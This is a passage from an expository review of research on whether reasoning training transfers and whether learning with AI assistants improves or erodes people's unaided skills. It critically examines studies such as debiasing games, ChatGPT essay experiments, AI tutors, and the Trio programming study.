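People seem to find it harder to notice that the rule applies than to use it. In another experiment, people had to explain why a traveller who loves her first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she returns. Only 5% of students with no statistical training suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. In a version where the diner chose his meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. Among a group of research staff, nearly all with doctorates in science, 80% thought of chance in the first version.

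### Different subjects teach different reasoning

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The best objection is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

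Psychology and medical students became much better at such questions, while law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Law, psychology and medical students all got better at "if … then" problems, such as deciding which forms an airport official must check to make sure that everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning.

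These results fit what the students were learning. Psychology and medicine deal with uncertain evidence, law deals with permissions and obligations, and the first years of chemistry require little reasoning about either. If maturing alone explained the gains, the chemistry students should have improved too. But students chose their own subjects, and those who choose psychology may be readier to learn this kind of reasoning. The follow-up also included only 18 chemistry students, though chemistry students at a second university showed no significant improvement either.

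Some rules are much harder to teach. In one puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people give the correct answer, A and 7. Lehman and colleagues report that a course in formal logic did not help students with such puzzles, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. They suggest that people most easily learn rules they already partly know from daily life. This would explain why lessons in Latin grammar or formal logic do little for everyday reasoning.

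### Critical thinking courses

Critical thinking courses teach a broader set of skills, such as spotting assumptions and judging whether a conclusion follows. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) averaged 341 effect sizes from experiments and found a gain of 0.30 SD on standardised tests of critical thinking. Teaching worked better when it included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) estimated that students gain 0.59 SD over a normal college education. This larger gain was measured only in students, so it includes whatever they would have gained by growing older.

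Researchers often use tests such as the Watson-Glaser, in which people read short passages and judge what follows from them. A course may give students a lot of practice at this same task. The 0.30 SD effect is therefore good evidence that courses improve the skills they teach, but weaker evidence that students argue better at home or at work.

### Training people out of biases

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two ways to reduce predictable errors of judgement, such as confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes). The researchers randomly assigned people to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both explained the biases and how to counter them, and the game also gave practice and personal feedback.

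In the first experiment, the game reduced overall bias by 1.68 SD immediately and by 1.11 SD eight weeks later. The video reduced it by 0.69 SD and 0.66 SD at the same two points. For confirmation bias alone, the game produced a reduction of 0.58 SD after eight weeks, and the video 0.26 SD.

These figures measure improvement on people's own earlier scores, with no untrained group, so they aren't comparable with figures from controlled trials of cognitive training. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the game worked better than the video, but feedback may not be the reason, because the game also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics. In a second experiment, on other biases, the video did almost as well as the game after 12 weeks (1.07 against 1.16 SD).

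The game taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the test covered six. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.24 SD on the three they had been taught and by 0.65 SD on the other three. Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised. But it would be strange for a lesson to have more effect on the forms it didn't cover. The study had no untrained group, so it is hard to know what caused the larger gain.

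A later field test did have a comparison group. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, gave a game of this kind to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Students played it either before or after working on a business case in one of their courses, depending on the training schedule, and did not know that the two were connected. The case, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, is about a motor-racing team that must decide whether to race. The story and the payoffs encourage people to race, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race.

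This is the best evidence that debiasing training transfers, although a classroom case has no real money or lives at stake, and the timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained first. It is also a single experiment, as PsyPost noted. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 adequate studies of whether such training lasts or transfers. Only one of them tested transfer to different tasks and contexts, and the three researchers judged the evidence insufficient to expect the training to improve real-life decisions much.

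In the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community, volunteers estimated the probability of real events such as elections and conflicts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over a control group in each of four years. Among other things, the training taught people to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates.

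Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In its simplest form, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is a small gain, but it came from very little teaching, and the forecasters had to apply what they learned over months to questions written after the training.

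### Far transfer, or a rule with many uses?

Apart from schooling, the successful programmes mostly taught explicit rules and showed how to apply them to varied examples. The programmes didn't need to be long. Feedback may help, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

The results count as far transfer on some of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions but not on others. The telephone survey differed from the course in subject, place and apparent purpose, and nobody reminded the students of the course. But the rule they needed was the one they had learned. Thorndike and Woodworth could have called it a shared element, which makes this near transfer of a rule that applies almost everywhere. Lehman and colleagues had predicted from the content of each subject which students would improve at what, so this explanation is not only after the fact.

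This second description is better because it also explains the failures. For example, Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well, were overconfident about general knowledge. The sceptics may be right that training doesn't enlarge a general capacity for reasoning, but teaching can still help people reason better about a wide range of problems.

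If someone taught Nadia, the trainee at the council, to always look for a comparison group, she should find more errors in research reports and be harder to fool with the mayor's crime figures or a diet advertisement. But she would probably be no better at deciding whether the landlord or the tenants were telling the truth.

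## The case that working with AI makes people more capable

Lessons can improve reasoning when they explain a useful rule and show how to apply it. Optimists think AI assistants can give such lessons to anyone at any hour. A student who can't follow a textbook's explanation of gene editing can ask a chatbot for a simpler one, then ask about any step that is still unclear. Few people could previously afford this kind of individual attention. A review cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that human tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average.

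AI may also teach by example. New employees usually learn expert methods slowly, by watching colleagues and occasionally hearing from a manager. An assistant trained on the best employees' work can suggest what those employees would do in the case a newcomer is handling. Optimists add that AI frees people from routine work, such as tidying up a draft, leaving more time for the parts of a job that teach them something.

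The best evidence for these claims comes from studies in which people had to manage alone afterwards.

### A week after studying with ChatGPT

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All the students could consult ordinary websites. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI, and students who were allowed it had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. Everyone then answered five questions under supervision, without help.

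About a week later, the students took a ten-question test and wrote an essay on a different question about the same topic, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect these tests, and none reported studying for them.

The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). The group kept 54% of its advantage in percentage points but about 75% in SDs. These figures differ because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out, with an SD of about 18 points instead of 25, so each point was a larger fraction of an SD.

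The later gain is also less certain than the first. Its *p*-value of 0.068 narrowly misses statistical significance. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 5.1 points after a week, with a *p*-value of 0.027. In October, they reported the lower figure from the same experiment, so the result depends partly on how they processed the data.

These averages include everyone in the AI group, only about 70% of whom used the ChatGPT account. If access made no difference to the rest, those who used the account gained about 0.41 SD on the first test (0.28 / 0.70, using unrounded figures). This is the same kind of calculation as the one for Norway's school reform.

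Some of the gain on the first test came from cheating. About 1% of the control group later admitted using forbidden help, and the share was nearly 10 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they left out the students who had admitted it, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Supervisors saw no cheating on the second test and no student admitted any, so the gain on that test is less likely to reflect cheating, but it is more likely than the first to be due to chance.

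### Explanations or finished essays

A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted them by whether the AI had helped students do their work, done it for them, or both. The table shows each group's lead over the control group in standard deviations. Graders marked the essays without knowing which students had used AI, and the researchers averaged the graders' marks with an AI model's.

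| Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay, AI allowed | Essay a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone allowed to use AI | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| AI helped them, mainly by explaining (46 students) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| AI did both (20 students) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| AI did the work (7 students) | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they wrote no better than the control group. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple economic model. In it, a student learns by putting effort into research (finding and reading material) or into writing the essay. If AI explains things well, the student learns more from each minute of research and so does more of it. If AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves it, so the student puts less effort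 into both research and writing and learns less.

The model is plausible, but seven students are far too few to confirm it. They also chose how to use AI, and on average they knew more about their topic at the start than the other students did. The count of seven is also disputable, because an AI model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in this group.

The evidence gives only modest support to the idea that AI frees up time. Students in the AI group spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on research, or roughly an extra minute and a half. The control group improved by about 26 points over the whole session. Even if all of that improvement came from the 14 or 15 minutes they spent on research, another minute and a half would add fewer than 3 points. Most of the 7-point gain must come from something else, and better explanations are the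 obvious candidate.

Both groups also spent about 33 minutes on the task, because they had little else to do in the laboratory. A student at home who finishes an essay in ten minutes may stop working and go out. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI will increase learning overall.

The AI group mainly gained knowledge of one topic, carbon capture. Their later essays improved most in the use of evidence (0.35 SD), which could reflect better reasoning, but could also reflect remembering more facts to cite. An essay on an unrelated topic would have helped separate the two explanations.

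### AI tutors in schools

Schools can also use AI that is set up to teach. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial of a tutoring feature in Google's Gemini assistant, run by the company's LearnLM Team in Sierra Leone. The team randomly chose some of 48 mathematics classes to use the tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others continued as normal. On a final test without AI, the classes with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher.

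The design has several strengths. The researchers registered their plan in advance, the trial took place in ordinary schools, and the AI was part of existing lessons, so extra teaching time is unlikely to explain the gain. But about a fifth of the 1,763 enrolled students are missing from the analysis, and Google tested its own product. The test also came at the end of the programme, so it can't show how long the gain lasted.

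In a trial with 759 secondary-school students in Nigeria, practising English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance had a similar benefit. Students improved by 0.24 SD on a test of English and by 0.21 SD on their school's regular end-of-term exam. The second result matters because the school did not design its exam around the chatbot. However, the sessions took place after school, so some of the benefit may have come from extra hours of English.

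In Berlin, 334 university students studied two excerpts from an economics textbook, some of them with an AI tutor that drew on the text. Those who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than those who had only the textbook.

Students in these trials gained knowledge and skills in school mathematics, English and economics, and most schools would want those gains for their own sake.

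### Support agents during system failures

Evidence from the workplace covers a longer period. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered questions about a US company's business software. During customer chats, an AI system suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. With the system, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the system did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

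Those figures measure assisted performance. But the system sometimes failed for minutes or hours, as it did one morning in September 2020 when an engineer's test crashed it. Agents then had to work without its suggestions and without warning, which let the researchers measure their unaided performance. If relying on the suggestions had eroded agents' own skill, they should have been slower during failures than before the system arrived.

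Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI system failed, customer support agents had chats that were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had AI. Agents who had used the system for one month were hardly any faster without it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

One would expect that pattern if people were learning from the suggestions. Managers had time to review only a few of each agent's chats, and often told agents little more than to be quicker. The AI system suggested particular sentences, and agents who used them could see immediately how the customer reacted.

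But failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have asked different questions at those times. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before while the system was working, so the estimates, taken literally, would mean that agents saved more time without the AI than with it, which is hard to believe. The researchers also couldn't tell whether agents solved the problem in a given chat, and a shorter chat isn't necessarily a better one. Finally, agents chose whether to follow the suggestions, and those who did may have been keener to improve.

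The study is still good evidence against the idea that workers inevitably lose their skills within months of getting an AI assistant. It also complicates the lesson from the student essays, because this system wrote the replies, yet the agents who relied on it most seem to have learned the most. One reason may be that agents dealt with similar problems every day. They could reuse a good reply many times, whereas a student who submits an essay on CRISPR may never think about the subject again.

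The agents gained a job skill. Half of their chats were about payroll and tax or account access, and no evidence shows that they improved at anything outside customer support.

The results for other workers are mixed. According to Contractor and Reyes, a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Among the support agents, beginners benefited most, at least while the AI was available. A senior lawyer may be better able to see why a draft is good, while a support agent can learn from the customer's answer.

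### Go and chess players

Board games allow an even longer view, because players compete without help and leave a record of every move. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The period includes 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

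Shin and colleagues found that Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They judged each move with a program that plays better than any human, comparing the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the program would have made. If those chances were 49% and 52%, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and the improvement was associated with this novelty.

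The study has no comparison group, because the whole profession gained access to such programs at about the same time, and other changes in training could have contributed. Using an AI program to judge people who learn from AI programs is also somewhat circular, because a player who memorises an opening that a program rates highly will score well even without understanding it. The new moves make it unlikely that players were only imitating earlier players, but they don't rule out imitation of the programs.

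Chess offers a better comparison because chess computers reached players in different places at different times. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used these differences and found that the computers helped players improve, mainly by replacing human training partners where these were scarce. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes.

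In both games, people practised with AI and then played without it, often years after they first used it. These are the longest-lasting gains in the optimists' case, but they are gains in playing a single game, and research on chess and general ability gives little reason to expect them to help elsewhere.

### A famous average and its retraction

A single study's result can be due to chance, so many people have relied on meta-analyses. The best known was by Wang and Fan (2025), who averaged 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. An effect that large would place the median student using ChatGPT above about 81% of students without it, and would be three times the effect of human tutoring.

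The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the notice referred to "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without listing them. Other papers had cited it about 270 times. One critic had noted much earlier that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. A reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found that correcting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and left no evidence of a benefit.

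In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 51 papers that Wang and Fan had included. They found a duplicate, a retracted paper, one that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis. They examined 46 comparisons in the remaining papers, after setting aside two in which students had not used ChatGPT themselves. Ten did not measure learning directly, and in another eight the students could use ChatGPT during the final test.

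That last error is mistaking assisted performance for unaided performance. One such study compared translations a group made with ChatGPT to translations a control group made by hand. The comparison shows that ChatGPT translates well, but it doesn't show that anyone learned to translate.

The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18 of the 28 comparisons that measured unaided learning. Lawson and colleagues could confirm in only two of those 18 that the groups had otherwise received similar teaching, similar practice for the test and equal time. Six clearly failed on at least one of these points, and the papers gave too little information to judge the other ten. A similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues (2025), which reported an effect of 0.70 SD, had the same problems. Only one of its 27 favourable comparisons that measured unaided learning had clearly comparable groups.

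Typically, the ChatGPT group received feedback or help with problems and the control group received none, so any benefit might come from having feedback, which a teacher could also give. Optimists reasonably reply that teachers in many schools have no time to give more feedback, so the choice is between feedback from AI and none at all. For those schools, a comparison with no feedback is the useful one, provided that students take the final test alone. But it can't show that AI teaches better than other sources of the same help.

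### What 1,840 results add up to

Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses covering chatbots and older kinds of AI. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.000 to 0.323, so the average effect is probably positive and fairly small, though it could be zero.

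They also calculated a 95% prediction interval, which ran from −1.521 to 1.908 SD. A prediction interval concerns the effect in a new study, which may be far from the average. Its approximate formula is:

average ± 1.96 × √(*τ*² + SE²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and SE is the standard error of the average. Adding studies reduces SE but not *τ*, so if the true effects differ, the prediction interval stays wide even when the average is known exactly. The interval is 3.43 SD wide, which implies that *τ* is nearly 0.9, or more than four times the average effect.

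The average effect of 0.196 SD is of little help to a headteacher deciding whether to introduce an AI tutor. At the lower end of the interval, the median student with the tutor would do worse than about 94% of students without it. At the upper end, that student would do better than about 97% of them. If the effects follow a bell curve, there is about a 41% chance that the effect in the headteacher's school would be negative.

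Some of this variation probably comes from poor measurement, so it doesn't show that AI tutors do such enormous harm or good. The pool is likely to include results of the kind that Lawson and colleagues criticised, and a study that lets students use ChatGPT in the final test can produce a huge effect even if they learned nothing. Bartoš and colleagues also couldn't find a type of study in which AI consistently helped, and studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results.

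The effects of AI on learning vary so much that their average describes hardly any particular use of AI, whereas one average described the far-transfer effects of cognitive training in chess, music and memory quite well. Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single effect size is therefore more convincing for AI than it was for cognitive training.

A smaller set of better studies avoids some of these problems. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomised studies with at least 50 students each, a control group without AI and a test that students took unaided. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They did not include their own experiment.

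This nearly matches the average from Bartoš and colleagues, but it is not corrected for publication bias. Six of the seven studies with fewer than 200 students reported at least one effect of 0.40 SD or more, while none of the seven larger studies reported an effect above 0.34 SD. In one of the larger studies, a Turkish trial of an unrestricted chatbot, students did worse than the control group. The larger effects in small studies suggest publication bias, although small studies may also use more intensive teaching. Only one of the 14 studies is listed as having a separate test of what students retained, and it was given after one week.

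Meta-analyses of single subjects also disagree. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) gives an average effect on learning of between 0.06 and 0.21 SD, depending on which study is left out. In mathematics, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which is updated as new studies appear, gives 0.50 SD after adjustment for publication bias. Its credible interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72, so the true average could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the effect of human tutoring.

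Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI can help people learn, as Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reports in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. But they object that the evidence is too poor to guide schools. Williamson worries that technology companies will now become the main source of trusted evidence about their own products. The trial in Sierra Leone shows why this problem is difficult, because a company was testing its own tutor, yet the trial was better designed than most of the academic studies.

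The optimists are right that people can learn from AI and still know more, or work better, after it is gone. But the evidence doesn't show whether AI also improves general reasoning. Wang and Fan reported a gain of 0.457 SD in "higher-order thinking", but their paper was retracted, and the reanalysis had already found no good evidence for the gain after correction. The trials in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Berlin tested school subjects, and the support agents were doing their usual job. A chatbot could presumably teach the law of large numbers as well as an experimenter with an urn of gumballs can. To find out whether its students reason better, researchers would have to give them a problem like the one about the new nurses, days or weeks later and without mentioning statistics.

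## The case that people learn less when AI does the work

A chatbot can teach someone the law of large numbers, but it can also give them the answer to why the new nurses seem less warm after a few weeks. Many people with a deadline will take the answer and move on. Pessimists think these people skip the work that would have taught them something.

A student working out 5/6 − 1/3 alone has to remember to find a common denominator. If she forgets, she may subtract the top numbers, then the bottom ones, and get 4/3. That is more than the 5/6 she started with, so she has a chance to notice the mistake and look for its cause. By the end she has practised recalling the rule and seen what goes wrong without it. A student who types "answer?" into a chatbot gets 1/2 without practising the rule or seeing why it is needed.

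Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". The geometry problems in mixed order and the spread-out postal training were examples, because both slowed people down during practice but helped them later. On this view, people do much of their learning by recalling ideas, struggling with them and correcting errors, and an instant answer removes all of that work.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that a student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot makes neither decision. This is their reply to the objection that calculators also remove work, yet few people now think they ruined mathematics. They use Shaw and Nave's (2026) term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

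The never-skilling argument is that people, like Nadia, may learn something while using AI, but less than they would have by doing the work themselves.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this idea, each about 15 minutes long, on a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the US. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so it could supply correct answers immediately. They removed it without warning before the last three problems, although people knew from the start that they would not have it for every problem. The control group worked alone throughout.

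Participants could skip any problem, and those who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows how participants did on the final three problems, when they had no AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Difference (SD) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
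|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This rule removed people with weak skills from the control group, but people with equally weak skills in the AI group could copy 12 correct answers and stay in. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

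This problem could explain the whole result. If the groups were equally able at the start, roughly 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the same rule without help. If none of those 44 solved any of the final problems, the other 141 must have averaged about 75%, as good as the control group.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their next experiment. All 667 recruits first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. Nobody could pass this pretest by copying, and the researchers excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions from the pretest, and removed it when they removed the other group's AI, so both groups saw the same sudden change on the screen.

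With these corrections, the effect fell from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). An effect of 0.20 SD here means about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. That is small, but it is the most trustworthy of the three figures. A similar gap (78% against 85%) remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems.

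Some differences between the groups remained. The instructions urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the AI. People in the control group may simply have had paper in front of them when the test began. One of the three test problems also exactly repeated a practice problem, so some of the control group's advantage could come from remembering it.

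In the reading experiment, people read pairs of short texts. In one pair, an analyst warns that a library will face longer queues if it abolishes late fees, and other researchers argue that such problems fade after a few years. People chose how those researchers would respond to the analyst. The AI group answered five such questions with GPT-5 and three without it. The effect was larger than in the corrected fractions experiment, but tips in the control group's sidebar, such as how to eliminate wrong answers, may have widened the gap between the groups, because the AI group never saw them.

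Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. They may find ordinary work slow after getting answers in seconds, and if they never work through a hard problem alone, they may not learn that they can. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either, and the evidence on skipping is weaker than the evidence on correct answers. The difference in skipping was significant only in the experiment with the selection problem and in the reading experiment. People's pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had much less reason to keep trying without the AI than a student in an exam would.

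In the experiment with the pretest, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Asking for hints rather than answers may not explain the higher score. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, although both had practised alone. Those 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, despite similar pretest scores, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

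Everyone took the test immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour. If the AI group mostly lacked ten minutes of practice, another ten minutes might have let them catch up. Not every experiment finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which help improved performance while people had it, but the researchers detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards.

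### Programmers who met fewer errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for their kind of work, rather than a skill most adults have half forgotten, such as fractions. They recruited 52 software developers who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

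The AI group scored 0.74 SD lower. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, usually described as "17% lower", and a relative drop of about a quarter. Because each group had only 26 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true effect could be as small as the one for fractions or several times larger.

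The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the assistant did help people get the work done.

This study gives the best support for the idea that people learn from their errors. The median developer ran into three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. Some of these were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. A developer might, for instance, give Trio the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. To fix that, the developer has to understand how Trio starts a task, which is the kind of knowledge the quiz tested. The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code, as one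 would expect if the control group had learned from its own errors. However, Shen and Tamkin did not preregister this breakdown by question type.

They also watched recordings of the screens and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
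| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Good programmers may ask better questions. The people who had the AI fix their code spent the longest and scored the lowest, perhaps because they were struggling from the start.

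Some developers pasted in the AI's code and others copied it out by hand. Copying by hand took longer, but those who did it scored no better on the quiz. If effort matters, it has to be effort spent on the idea being learned. AI could therefore help some learners by saving them work that teaches little, such as typing or hunting for a missing bracket.

The quiz came minutes after the tasks and tested a library the developers did not need to learn for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin say future studies should follow people over months at real companies. Their result clearly shows slower learning within an hour, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* rightly warns against citing it as proof of a lasting loss of skill.

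Participants in online experiments may use AI even when told not to. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and checked everyone's screen recordings. Liu and colleagues, who also recruited online, only asked people not to use outside help, though they required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use.

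### Ten years of mathematics problems

Hour-long experiments can't show what years of AI use do to students. Larger studies often compare people who use AI with people who don't. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of about 26,000 Chinese students in which AI users scored 20% lower in exams. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But people who find the work hard have more reason to ask for help, so gaps like these can appear even if AI does no harm.

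Rismanchian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing types of problem instead of types of student. Their data come from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Some of its problems are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot. Others require the student to read a graph and move points or lines on the screen, and until recently chatbots were of little help with these. If students began to hand their work to AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they should have spent less time on word problems but not on graph problems.

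The researchers had 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. For each topic in each quarter of a year, they took the average logarithm of the time students spent and fitted this model:

log time = level for the topic + level for the quarter + *β* × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

The level for the topic accounts for some topics always taking longer. The level for the quarter removes anything that affects all problems alike, such as a less able year group or a change to the website. The remaining term, *β*, is the rate at which word problems diverge from graph problems after ChatGPT's release.

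For college students, *β* was −0.0284, so the time they spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that compounds to a 27% fall (*e*^(11 × −0.0284) ≈ 0.73). The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots.

Rismanchian and colleagues found strong evidence that many students were using AI, rather than simply becoming quicker at word problems. They looked at 12.2 million response times from a related test that US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses, which some students take under supervision and others at home. After ChatGPT's release, students at home sped up on word problems by about 12% relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't speed up at all.

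It doesn't yet show that they learned less. To test that, the researchers needed correct and incorrect answers, and they had much less of this data. The placement test matches most questions to each student, which would distort comparisons over time, so they used only the one question in 30 that it assigns at random. That left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 problems. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (*p* = 0.037).

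When the odds of a correct answer fall by 25%, the share of students who answer correctly falls by less than 25%. If 60% of students used to get a problem right, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Reducing the odds by a quarter gives 1.125, which means about 53% now get it right. The confidence interval is wide, running from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

The researchers also checked the result by shuffling the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. In 5.6% of the shuffles, the effect was at least as large as the one observed, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. When they shuffled labels only among problems of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. The fall in learning is therefore much less certain than the fall in study time.

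Among students who took the test at home, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues think this reversal almost rules out explanations other than AI, because a change in the curriculum or in the students should have moved both groups' scores in the same direction. But the two results could have different causes. Students at home could look up answers during the test, which would raise their scores whether or not their skills had improved, and something else could have lowered the supervised scores.

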